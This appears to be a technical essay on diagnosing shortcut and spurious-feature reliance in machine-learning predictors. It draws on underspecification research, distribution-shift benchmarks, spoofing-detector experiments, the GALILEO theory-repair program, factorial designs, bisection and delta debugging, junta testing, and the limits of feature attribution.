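### Equal on the usual test, different on the new one

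D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Testing on such data gives no reason to prefer one of them. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, may then determine which shortcuts the network learns.

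In other cases, a predictor needs the spurious feature to get the best score on the old data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. A mark records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on such photographs has to use the marks. Every predictor trained to be as accurate as possible on these photographs should then fail in much the same way once the marks are gone.

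Retraining can distinguish the two situations. Suppose a tester trains ten copies of a network with different seeds and measures how much accuracy each loses on conflicting cases. If all ten lose about 25 points, the training data or the method probably has to change. If the losses range from 0 to 50 points, the training procedure is underspecified, and the developer can use conflicting cases to choose a better copy. In that case, a good result for one copy doesn't guarantee a good result for another, even if both are trained with the same code and data.

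In *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), networks that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs still left a large spread, so the random seed wasn't the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

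A related case appears in the October 2026 study of titanium alloys by Redad Mehdi and collaborators, published in *Communications Materials* and reported by Radar Digital. The usual test couldn't distinguish the network that relied on noise from the one that didn't. This is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the two networks had different training data. A natural next test would use records from an instrument with a different background, where the network that relied on noise should lose much more accuracy than the other.

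### Benchmarks on which old and new accuracy rise together

Unlike the tissue slides, most of the datasets that Miller and colleagues examined showed a close link between a model's accuracy on old data and its accuracy on new data. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared the two accuracies on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later test set built to imitate the original. The figure was 99.6% for a similar imitation of ImageNet and 98.4% for the satellite images. Models often lost accuracy on the new data but stayed in nearly the same order, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line.

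Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models that score higher on the old data also score higher on the new data. If the new data broke an important shortcut, the ranking should change, because the models that gained most from the shortcut on the old data would lose most on the new. Many researchers have therefore taken the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to the benchmarks instead. They derive conditions under which testing on new data reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the pattern.

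The chest tube shows why a weaker link may not be enough. Suppose one predictor uses the tube and scores 95% on agreeing cases and 70% on conflicting ones, while another ignores it and scores 90% on both. If a share *p* of the cases agree, the first predictor does better when

$$95p+70(1-p)>90,$$

which means whenever *p* is above 80%. A new hospital where tube and label agree in 85% of cases weakens the link, yet the predictor that uses the tube still wins, by 91.25% to 90%. Comparing overall accuracies would favour the wrong predictor at both hospitals, while the table would still show the 25-point cost.

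*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows how much the relation between accuracy on old and new data depends on training. In one experiment, the test set of coloured digits had a weaker link between colour and label than the training set. When few training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate on data like the training set were also more accurate on the test set, a pattern called accuracy on the line, but the relation reversed when many labels were wrong. With noisy labels on satellite images, the relation also reversed in networks trained until they fitted the wrong labels, but not in networks stopped earlier. Accuracy on the line can therefore hold even when a shortcut has weakened, and its absence may partly reflect how the models were trained.

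Few benchmarks vary both the shortcut and the kind of site, as the two-by-two table requires. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the waterbird and celebrity photographs contain an explicit shortcut but no new kind of site, while the satellite images come from later years but don't reverse a link found in training. Coloured digits have both, but they are much simpler than real images. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly separates diversity shift, where the test data contain new kinds of input, from correlation shift, where the link between feature and label changes. It classes PACS, a popular benchmark of photographs, paintings, sketches and other images, under diversity shift.

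### Reversals hidden in the average

A shortcut can fail for some cases in new data even while classifiers' average accuracy on the new data still rises with their accuracy on the old data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the classifiers, accuracy on old and new data had a correlation of 0.86.

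The researchers then searched the new images for a subset on which the relation reversed. Their method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible, with a penalty for selecting more or fewer images than the user asked for. On the 55,000 images selected, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so classifiers that did better on the old data tended to do worse on these. The researchers measured this correlation on classifiers they had not used to select the images.

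Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. On the images that classifiers most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, and on randomly selected images it remained strongly positive. The reversal was weaker, but still present, when the researchers selected images with one family of network designs and tested with another. On the other benchmarks, the largest clearly reversed subset ranged from about half of a collection of online comments to 6% of the sketches in PACS.

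However, the method selects images that produce a reversal and then measures the reversal on those same images. Testing new classifiers guards against a result that depends on particular models, but estimating how common such reversals are would require new images. Consistent differences in labelling could also reverse the relation, since the classifiers that had best learned the old convention would then do worst. The search also doesn't identify the shortcut. The selected X-rays included more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung (68%, compared with 61% overall), which gives a tester a first feature to investigate. For everyday photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but answers such as "extreme weather conditions" were unreliable.

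A shortcut can also still work on a new dataset because that dataset contains it too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying text. One known shortcut is to choose a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. The study divided ordinary SQuAD test questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy each model lost on the second kind. This measurement corresponds to the old hospital's row of the table.

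They then checked whether accuracy on other datasets ranked the models in the same order as this direct measure, averaged over five shortcuts. On their measure of agreement, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test. Among the new datasets, it was 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Even with NewsQA, the top-ranked model could be one that relied on shortcuts 23% more.

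Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of model on each dataset to see whether the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on SearchQA or another dataset, TriviaQA, lost about five times as much accuracy without the SQuAD shortcuts as a model trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for ranking models by how much they rely on shortcuts, so a dataset that teaches a shortcut may still help detect it.

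Benchmarks made specifically for spurious correlations have a similar problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that remedies that do best on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise choosing a remedy by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

### Selective failure in detectors of fake speech

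Comparing predictors can help to distinguish a broken shortcut from a general loss of quality. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* with networks that tell real speech from synthetic speech. In their main training collection, ASVspoof 2019, real and fake recordings contain different amounts of silence. For several kinds of fake, the silence before the first word would almost be enough to identify them.

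Two of the networks had the same design and the same source of training recordings. The researchers trained one with artificial noise added to the recordings. For the other, they also trimmed silences, added echoes and simulated telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission. They then added four seconds of silence to the start of every test recording, real or fake. The table gives the detection cost, a weighted measure of errors in which lower is better.

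| | Network trained with added noise | Network also trained with trimmed silences |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on unaltered recordings | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| Cost with added silence | about 0.26 | about 0.18 |
| Relative change from added silence | +6,307% | −11% |
| Relative change from a GSM telephone codec | +81% | +68% |

The 6,307% increase is so large partly because the first network's cost started near zero. In absolute terms, its cost still rose by about 0.25, while the other network's fell by about 0.02. The codec test, which used a later collection called ASVspoof 2021, affected both networks about equally. Rubio and colleagues interpret a rise in only one network's cost as a sign of a shortcut, and a similar effect on both as a sign of generally harder conditions. When they removed all sound below 2 kHz, both networks' costs rose steeply, which they attribute to the loss of genuine evidence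 about how the speech was made.

A selective failure alone doesn't prove that a network relied on a shortcut. The second network was trained on recordings with altered silences, and such training can make a network robust to a condition that was never a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger here because silence also predicted the label in the training data.

Results on ASVspoof 2021 support the same reading. Its organisers had removed the opening silence from the real recordings, which disturbed the pattern the first network had learned. Adding silence to every recording lowered that network's cost by 20%, presumably because it partly restored the pattern. Rubio and colleagues trained another network with more data, from an additional collection with the same difference in silences, but added silence still multiplied its cost by about 16. Trimming silences during training helped,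 but the resulting network did much worse than the first on unaltered recordings, and the figures don't show how much of the first network's advantage there came from the shortcut.

### Removing the image or changing the answer options

To test a large model that answers questions about images, one can remove the image and keep the question. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of four-option questions about X-rays with the images and 60% without them. Random guessing would get 25% right, so the text must often point to the answer. Some of the accuracy above chance may be legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms are evidence about the disease. The rest may come from the wording or from implausible wrong options.

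A high score without images shows that the questions can be answered from the text alone, but the model may still use the images when it has them. To check this, the tester can replace the image with one that still fits the text but makes a different option correct. If the model repeats its old answer, it is relying on the text rather than the image.

Changing the answer options tests for other shortcuts. If the tester only reorders them, the model should still choose the same answer. The tester can also replace the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the correct answer. A model that picks whichever option looks most familiar will now choose a wrong one. But this version may be harder for people too, and a model may be biased against "none of the above". The tester therefore needs to compare the result with accuracy on questions where "none of the above" is also correct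 but the three wrong options are unfamiliar. If the model does much worse when the wrong options look familiar, their familiarity is probably misleading it.

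## Tracing unexpected variation to the variable behind it

Suppose a predictor gives comparable patients different scores at two hospitals. The hospitals may differ in their scanners, in how their staff position patients and in how heavily they compress image files. A tester who knows only that the scores differ can't tell which of these to correct.

*Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics* (Bundy and Chan, 2008) describes a plan for a similar problem in physics. The plan, called Inconstancy, repairs a theory when a supposedly constant quantity turns out to vary. It starts from measurements of the quantity under different circumstances, identifies a circumstance that varies along with the quantity, and redefines the quantity as a function of that circumstance. Curve fitting then estimates the function, and measurements at new values test it.

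### The Inconstancy plan in symbols

Bundy and Chan write *O*ₜ for the theory and *O*ₛ for a set of observations. The plan applies when three conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
O_t &\vdash \mathit{stuff}(x) ::= c(x),\\
O_s\big(V(s,b_i)=v_i\big) &\vdash \mathit{stuff}(s)=c_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,\\
O_t &\vdash c_i\neq c_j \quad\text{for some } i\neq j.
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows from the theory or observations on its left. In the first line, the theory defines the quantity, *stuff*, as *c*(*x*), where *x* is whatever the quantity already depends on. In the second, *s* is the measured case and *bᵢ* describes the circumstances of measurement *i*, in which the suspected variable *V* had the value *vᵢ* and the measured quantity was *cᵢ*. The third line requires at least two measurements to differ. *V* must not be something the quantity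 already depends on.

The repair replaces the old definition with

$$\nu(\mathit{stuff}) ::= \lambda y,x.\;F\big(c(x),V(x,y)\big).$$

Here *ν* marks the repaired version, and *λy*, *x* means it is a function of the circumstances *y* as well as *x*. *Theory Evolution in Physics* (Bundy, 2013) describes this kind of change as a function gaining an argument. The contradiction disappears because the measurements are now values of one function under different circumstances. *F* is unknown at first, so the plan estimates it by fitting a curve to the pairs of *vᵢ* and *cᵢ*.

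The plan keeps each set of observations separate from the theory and from the other sets. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if all the statements were pooled, every diagnostic pattern would match. A match would then be uninformative, as Lehmann, Chan and Bundy (2013) point out in *A Higher-Order Approach to Ontology Evolution in Physics*.

Bundy and Chan's main example is the gravitational constant *G*. Stars far from the centre of a spiral galaxy orbit faster than Newton's theory predicts from the visible matter. One proposed explanation keeps *G* constant and adds unseen matter. Another, modified Newtonian dynamics, makes *G* depend on the star's acceleration. Under this second explanation, the fitted function should return the usual value of *G* when the acceleration is well above 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, and a larger value when it is well below. Someone who measured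 only stars near the centre would see no dependence, so Bundy and Chan ask for many observations over a wide range of accelerations.

Later versions of the plan also apply when the measurements agree with one another but not with the theory. Chan (2013), in *Ontology Evolution in Physics*, considers the plan a poor choice in that case, because nothing shows that the quantity varies. Similarly, if a predictor's scores are equally low at every hospital, comparing the hospitals' scanners won't explain why.

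### Boyle's law

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. Suppose a physicist forgets the condition about temperature and expects the product never to change. For one mole of gas, the product is about 2,270 joules at 273 K, where ice melts, and 3,101 joules at 373 K, where water boils. The two values differ, so the Inconstancy plan applies, with temperature *T* as the suspected variable. The new definition is

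$$\text{pressure}\times\text{volume}=F(2270,\,T).$$

The simplest function that fits both measurements is a straight line,

$$F = 2270 + 8.31\,(T-273),$$

which is almost exactly 8.31 × *T*, the ideal gas law for one mole. But an exponential curve also passes through both points, so the physicist has to test the two functions at a new temperature.

| Temperature | Straight line | Exponential curve | Ideal gas |
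|---|---|---|---|
| 323 K | 2,686 J | 2,653 J | 2,686 J |
| 573 K | 4,763 J | 5,787 J | 4,764 J |

New measurements are most useful where the predictions of the remaining explanations differ most. The two predictions differ by more than 20% at 573 K but by only about 1% at 323 K, where a slightly inaccurate pressure gauge could hide the difference.

Chan ran a version of this example through GALILEO, the program that implements the plan. Boyle's law already specifies a fixed temperature, so he altered the history to create a conflict. In his version, the theory gives the product as 1,400 at every temperature, but the observed values are 1,600 at 20 degrees and 2,000 at 25 degrees. GALILEO made the product depend on temperature and left *F* unspecified. The numbers are only illustrative. If the degrees are Celsius, the product for a real gas would rise by less than 2% between those temperatures,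 compared with 25% here. Both observed values are also exactly 80 times the temperature, so the simplest fit would make the product zero at zero degrees.

Chan notes that if the measurements used different amounts of gas, the plan would add the amount as another variable. That works if temperature and amount vary separately. But suppose the vessel leaks a tenth of its gas while warming from 273 K to 373 K. The product at 373 K would then be about 2,791 joules, and the fitted slope would be 5.2 joules per kelvin instead of 8.3. More measurements with the same leaky vessel would give the same wrong slope.

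### GALILEO's search for the faulty term

Even when researchers know which circumstance varies, they have to decide which part of the theory to change. Chan gives the example of a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. One repair makes mass a function of time, and another treats the rocket itself as something that changes over time.

Chan, Lehmann and Bundy (2011), in *GALILEO*, explain how the program searches for the part to change. It takes the expression that conflicts with the observations and tries to write it as *f*(*stuff*), where *stuff* is the part to change and *f* is the rest. For the galaxy, the conflicting expression is the predicted curve of orbital speed against distance from the centre. It combines a general rule for such curves with one particular galaxy, which allows at least three repairs:

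| Part to change | Meaning of the repair |
|---|---|
| The galaxy | The galaxy has a component that the theory left out |
| The general rule | The predicted curves of all galaxies need a new definition |
| This galaxy's curve | Only this one prediction changes |

The program can also look inside definitions. The theory defines orbital speed roughly as

$$\text{speed}=\sqrt{\frac{G\times\text{mass}}{\text{distance}}},$$

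so a search that starts from an unexpected speed can reach *G*.

The difficulty is that the matching algorithm returns every logically valid way of splitting the expression, and there were more than 20,000. Most of them have no physical meaning. Chan and colleagues used four rules to discard them:

- *Stuff* must not contain the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.
- Neither *f* nor *stuff* may contain a variable that the algorithm has left unfilled.
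- *Stuff* must contain at least one constant of the theory, such as *G* or a particular galaxy.
- Two functions that differ only in the order of their arguments count as one.

Without these rules, the search returned no solution for any test case, even with a low limit on how far it could go. With them, it left five candidates for the galaxy. Two of these were rather empty, since they apply an unspecified operation to the galaxy or its curve. Bundy's later list of rules excludes expressions of this form, which would leave only the three repairs in the table. For two other conflicts, about the energy of a bouncing ball and the heat of melting ice, the rules removed 57,000 candidates each, leaving 21 for the ball and 27 for the ice.

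These counts come from a related plan, which repairs a theory by adding an unseen component. For Inconstancy, Lehmann and colleagues report one surviving candidate, *G*, in the gravity example and three in an example about the speed of light. But they had reduced the gravity theory to the minimum needed to run the test, and a fuller theory would probably have produced more candidates. With higher search limits, some of their cases returned millions of candidates before pruning. The historically accepted repair was always among the survivors, though the researchers already knew it when they wrote the theories.

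GALILEO also relied heavily on its user. The user had to write the physics in formal logic, which Lehmann and colleagues describe as very demanding and time-consuming. For Inconstancy, the user supplied one theory, at least two sets of observations and the expressions that varied unexpectedly. The user usually also had to guide the proof that the conflict followed from these. Finally, the user chose among the surviving candidates, some of which involved repeating a measurement instead of changing a law.

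Most importantly for a tester, the user also decided which circumstances might matter. Chan states that this choice takes place outside the system. In his version of Boyle's law, the observations were already labelled with their temperatures. GALILEO therefore automated the search for the term to change, but not for the circumstance that made it vary.

### Three circumstances at two hospitals

When a learned predictor's output varies unexpectedly, we usually don't know which circumstance is responsible. Suppose the diseased patients in the earlier example, whose scores average 0.80 at hospital A and 0.62 at hospital B, are equally sick. B has a different scanner, positions patients differently and compresses its images more heavily. Because all three changed together, we can't separate their effects using the records, just as the physicist with the leaky vessel couldn't separate the effect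 of temperature from that of the amount of gas.

A factorial design separates them by testing every combination. The tester selects 50 of A's patients, images each one on both scanners in both positions, and saves every image with both compression settings. This requires four exposures and produces eight files per patient. If the extra X-rays are unacceptable, a physical model of the chest could replace the patients, although the predictor might respond to it differently. The average scores below are invented.

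| Scanner | Positioning | Compression | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | Light | 0.80 |
| A's | A's | Heavy | 0.78 |
| A's | B's | Light | 0.78 |
| A's | B's | Heavy | 0.76 |
| B's | A's | Light | 0.74 |
| B's | A's | Heavy | 0.64 |
| B's | B's | Light | 0.72 |
| B's | B's | Heavy | 0.62 |

The last row applies all of B's settings to A's patients and reproduces B's average of 0.62, so these three circumstances are enough to explain the gap. If the last row had been 0.70, the tester would have had to look for another cause of the remaining 0.08, such as a difference between the patients.

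The main effect of the scanner is the average score on B's scanner minus the average on A's, over all combinations of the other settings. Here it is 0.68 − 0.78, or −0.10. Scanner and compression also interact, because heavy compression lowers the score by 0.02 on A's scanner but by 0.10 on B's. By convention, the interaction is half the difference between these effects, or −0.04.

These effects also divide up the variance of the eight averages. When each circumstance has two settings and every combination occurs equally often, an effect of size *E* contributes (*E*/2)²:

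| Source | Effect on score | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | −0.10 | 0.0025 | 64% |
| Compression | −0.06 | 0.0009 | 23% |
| Scanner with compression | −0.04 | 0.0004 | 10% |
| Positioning | −0.02 | 0.0001 | 3% |

The other interactions are zero in this example. The shares apply only to the settings the tester chose. If the tester used heavier compression and its effect doubled, its contribution to the variance would quadruple.

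Changing one circumstance at a time would have taken less work but been misleading. Starting from A's settings, B's scanner alone lowers the score by 0.06, and B's positioning and compression each lower it by 0.02. These separate effects add up to 0.10 of the 0.18 gap. The other 0.08 appears only when B's scanner and heavy compression occur together. Lighter compression would therefore recover 0.10 at B but only 0.02 at a hospital with A's scanner.

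With ten circumstances of two settings each, a full design has 1,024 combinations, so testers often run only part of it. Suppose the tester runs just four of the eight combinations above: A's settings throughout, and the three combinations with exactly two of B's settings. The averages are 0.80, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.76. The estimated effects of scanner and compression are correct, but B's positioning seems to raise the score by 0.02 instead of lowering it. This happens because the only image type that combines B's scanner with heavy compression has A's positioning, so the interaction lowers the average for A's positioning. Testers can use a partial design to narrow a long list of circumstances, but should then run the full design on those that remain.

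### Confirming the cause on a new scanner

A tester can't use a result such as "B's scanner lowers the score" to predict how a third scanner will affect the score. To follow the last steps of the Inconstancy plan, the tester has to replace the scanner's name with a property measurable on any scanner, such as image noise.

With only two scanners, every property that differs between them explains the variation equally well. Suppose B's scanner produces noisier images and also has larger pixels. A useful third scanner would have noise as low as A's but pixels as large as B's. With A's positioning and light compression, the tester should expect an average of about 0.80 if noise is responsible and 0.74 if pixel size is. An average of 0.77 might mean that both contribute, while 0.65 would point to some other property. The tester should write down these predictions before imaging anyone on the new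 scanner.

Compression is easier to study because it already has a numerical scale and software can apply any level to a stored image. The tester can fit a curve to the predictor's results at several levels and check it at others. The levels should cover the whole range in use, since compression may have no effect on the predictions up to some point and then quickly make them worse, much as the proposed change in *G* appears only at very low accelerations.

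### Where the parallel with physics breaks down

Formally, the Inconstancy plan triggers whenever two values differ, and two average scores almost always differ. A tester therefore needs to allow for some variation between scores, as Bundy and Chan allow for experimental variation when they compare measured curves.

Suppose repeated images of the same patient under the same conditions have scores with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 exposures on each scanner, the standard error of the scanner effect is about 0.014, provided that the change of scanner affects all patients alike. The scanner effect of −0.10 is about seven standard errors from zero, but the positioning effect of −0.02 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero and could easily be noise. Using a different patient for every exposure would make both effects harder to detect. If scores vary between patients with a standard deviation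 of 0.25, the standard error rises to 0.035. Varying three circumstances gives seven effects to test, including interactions, so the tester should correct for multiple tests.

The tester should also check whether the scanner's effect varies from patient to patient, because opposite changes in different patients cancel out in a main effect. This requires at least two exposures of some patients under identical conditions. Otherwise, a real difference between patients can't be distinguished from noise.

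Correlated circumstances are a more serious problem when the tester has only existing records. Suppose 90% of the images from B's scanner have heavy compression, compared with 10% of those from A's, and positioning is the same throughout. With the scores in the table, the average would be about 0.80 for A's scanner and 0.65 for B's. The simple difference of 0.15 overstates the scanner's main effect by half, because it includes much of the effect of compression. Comparing only images with the same compression corrects this, as long as both scanners have some images at each setting. If every image from B's scanner had heavy compression and every image from A's had light compression, no analysis of the records could separate the two effects. Even with partial overlap, the share of the variance credited to each circumstance can depend on which one the tester considers first.

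In physics, the fitted function becomes part of the repaired theory, whereas for a predictor it describes how the scores behave, and the tester still has to decide whether the predictor or the expected invariance is wrong.

Finally, a learned predictor has no readable definition to search. GALILEO could get from orbital speed to *G* because a formula in the theory linked them, and its pruning rules worked because the theory's terms had physical meanings. A neural network is also a formula, but it is made of many numerical weights, and usually none of them corresponds to "scanner" or "compression". The factorial experiment can show that noisy images lower the score, but not which calculation inside the network responds to the noise. To go further, the tester needs either more queries with altered images or access to the network's internals.

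## What can be located with and without access to the model's internals

A tester without access to a model's internals can choose any input but sees only the output. That can be enough to trace a difference in output to a single field of the input. Suppose two patient records differ in 1,024 fields, and a predictor labels one patient "ill" and the other "healthy". By testing ten mixtures of the two records, the tester can find a field that can change the label.

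### Ten queries for 1,024 fields

Let the two records be *x* and *y*, with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*y*). The tester builds a mixture *m* by taking half of the 1,024 differing fields from *y* and everything else from *x*. If *f*(*m*) ≠ *f*(*x*), the tester continues with *x* and *m*. Otherwise *f*(*m*) = *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*y*), and the tester continues with *m* and *y*. Either way, the new pair gets different outputs but differs in only 512 fields. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten rounds leave two inputs that differ in one field and still get different outputs, which proves that the output depends on that field. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, credits this observation to Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone.

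The search finds one field, and which one can depend on the order of the fields. Suppose there are only eight fields, with the scanner as field 3 and file compression as field 6. The predictor outputs "ill" for *x*, and "healthy" only when both the scanner and file compression fields come from *y*.

| Fields taken from *y* | Output | Where the search continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Ill | Fields 5 to 8 |
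| 1 to 6 | Healthy | Fields 5 and 6 |
| 1 to 5 | Ill | Field 6 |

The search ends at compression, but it would have ended at the scanner if the tester had added the fields in reverse order. A full factorial design would reveal both, though it would require testing 256 combinations of the eight fields.

The proof assumes that the predictor always gives the same output for the same input. If a two-valued output is wrong 5% of the time at random, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 99%, but takes 50 queries.

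The tester must also be able to change one field without changing the others. A scanner affects every pixel, so no group of pixels can serve as the "scanner field". Swapping blocks of pixels between two scans of one slide would show which block changes the decision, but not which property of the block is responsible.

Finally, the mixtures have to be sensible inputs. Mixing a man's record with a woman's may produce a record of a pregnant man, and an image made from two scans has seams. The output does depend on the field the search finds, but perhaps only for inputs that never occur in use. The field may also be legitimate evidence, so a tester looking for spurious dependence should start from two records that differ only in fields that should not matter.

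Bisection is less informative about scores than about decisions. For any mixture *m*,

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le |f(x)-f(m)|+|f(m)-f(y)|,$$

so at least one half of the fields accounts for half of the difference or more. By following the larger change each time, the tester can be sure of finding a field that accounts for at least 1/1,024 of the total. If the scores differ by 0.18, that is a change of less than 0.0002, far below any reasonable allowance. A large difference may simply be the sum of many tiny ones.

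### Delta debugging

*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, a related search that programmers use to find out why a program fails. It starts from a working case, a failing case and a list of the changes between them. It splits the changes into two sets and tests each. If either set still causes the failure, the search continues with that set. If neither does, it splits the changes more finely and tests each smaller set, as well as all the changes except that set. It stops when removing any single remaining change makes the failure disappear. In the eight-field example, it would return both scanner and compression, because the output is "healthy" only with both.

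A test can also be unresolved, for example when a combination of changes produces a program that won't run. In one case, a 178,000-line update to a debugger had introduced a fault, and Cleve and Zeller divided the update into 8,721 changes. Ideal bisection would have needed 14 tests, but nearly all combinations were unresolved, and the search took 470 tests to find the one change responsible. Grouping the changes by the function they belonged to reduced this to 97. In the worst case, *n* changes require *n*² + 3*n* tests, which is over a million for 1,024 changes. Someone testing a predictor can likewise save queries by grouping fields that belong together, such as age and date of birth.

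*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies delta debugging to learned models by removing parts of an input as long as the prediction stays the same. If the remaining fragment lacks the core feature, the model didn't need that feature for its answer. But the fragment may be unlike any real input. Standard delta debugging also assumes repeatable results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) proposes versions for tests whose outcome varies from run to run.

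### Does the predictor depend on only a few fields?

A *k*-junta is a function that depends on at most *k* of its *n* inputs. Blais gives a test that always accepts a *k*-junta and, with probability at least 2/3, rejects any function that differs from every *k*-junta on at least a fraction *ε* of inputs. The test needs on the order of *k*/*ε* + *k* log *k* queries, however large *n* is.

The method randomly sorts the fields into groups, then draws pairs of random inputs. For each pair, it takes all fields in the groups it hasn't yet set aside and copies their values from one input into the other. If this changes the output, the method bisects over those groups to find one that affects the output, and sets that group aside. Once it has found more than *k* such groups, it rejects the function.

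This method checks a stricter condition than most testers need. A predictor that relies on ten core fields but lets hundreds of others change its decision in one case in 1,000 is not a 10-junta, so the method is not guaranteed to accept it, even though the predictor may be well within the allowance. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, review tolerant testing, which must accept functions within a distance *ε*₁ of a *k*-junta and reject those beyond a larger distance *ε*₂. On ordinary computers, any tolerant method that fixes its queries in advance needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with √*k*. The best known adaptive method, which chooses queries based on earlier answers, still needs a number exponential in roughly the cube root of *k*. It is not known whether a much faster adaptive method exists, even when *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are as far apart as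 1% and 49%.

The difficulty comes from not knowing which fields are core. A tester who has a list of core fields can put all the others in a set *S* and estimate what Blais calls the influence of *S*,

$$\mathrm{Inf}_f(S)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq f(x \text{ with the fields in } S \text{ taken from } y)\big],$$

where *x* and *y* are random inputs. This is a flip rate, and the number of pairs needed to compare it with an allowance doesn't depend on the number of fields.

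Blais's guarantee also requires the fields to vary independently, which they rarely do in patient records. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) removes this requirement by measuring distance under an arbitrary, unknown distribution of inputs. *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) extends junta testing to functions of real numbers.

### Questions to an oracle

The same halving argument works on the proof of a false statement. *Towards a Theory of Diagnosis of Faulty Ontologies* (Bundy, 2011) considers a theory from which a false conclusion has been derived. The proof forms a tree, with the conclusion at the top, the premises of each step below it, and axioms at the bottom. Valid reasoning can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so any step with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. We can follow the false premises down to a false axiom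 by asking an oracle which premises are true.

A tree ten steps deep, with two premises at every step, has 1,024 axioms at the bottom. Ten questions are enough to find a false axiom, because if one premise of a false statement is true, the other must be false. Bundy instead asks about every premise, to find all the faults. The approach adapts a method Ehud Shapiro published in 1983 for debugging logic programs.

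The oracle answers questions but doesn't reveal its own theory. In ORS, a system that repairs the knowledge of a planning program, the oracles are other programs that provide services. Suppose the planner expects a request to pay £100, but the service requests £100 by credit card. The extra detail suggests that the planner's concept of payment needs another argument, even though the planner has no access to the service's rules. In GALILEO, a physics program, the oracle is the real world, which can be consulted only through measurements.

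In Bundy's setting, the oracle is opaque but the faulty theory is readable, so each question can be about a particular step in the reasoning. A closed predictor is itself opaque, so a tester can establish that compression changes the output but has no proof to trace back to the faulty calculation. The validator acts as Bundy's oracle, but can judge only whole inputs and outputs.

### Attribution scores and unknown shortcuts

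Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a word or pixel, a score for its contribution to the output. Some methods need access to the model's internals to calculate gradients, while others only need to query the model.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, including whether it uses a spurious feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

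Suppose a predictor's only feature is image noise, and its score is 0.80 at the reference level of 0 and 0.62 at level 2. A complete attribution method, whose attributions must sum to the change in score, assigns −0.18 to noise regardless of the scores in between. The score might fall steadily, reaching 0.71 at level 1, or it might already be 0.62 there. Halving the noise from level 2 would raise the score only in the first case. The attribution is the same in both cases, but a single query at level 1 would distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly find that, once the question is precise, repeated queries can outperform many complex attribution methods.

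If two correlated features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features. A faithful ranking has to change when retraining produces a model that relies on the other feature. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) add in *Feature salience* that a feature's importance score depends mainly on how much the feature stands out, not on how much information it carries about the label.

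Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on networks with known faults in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved no more than 10%.

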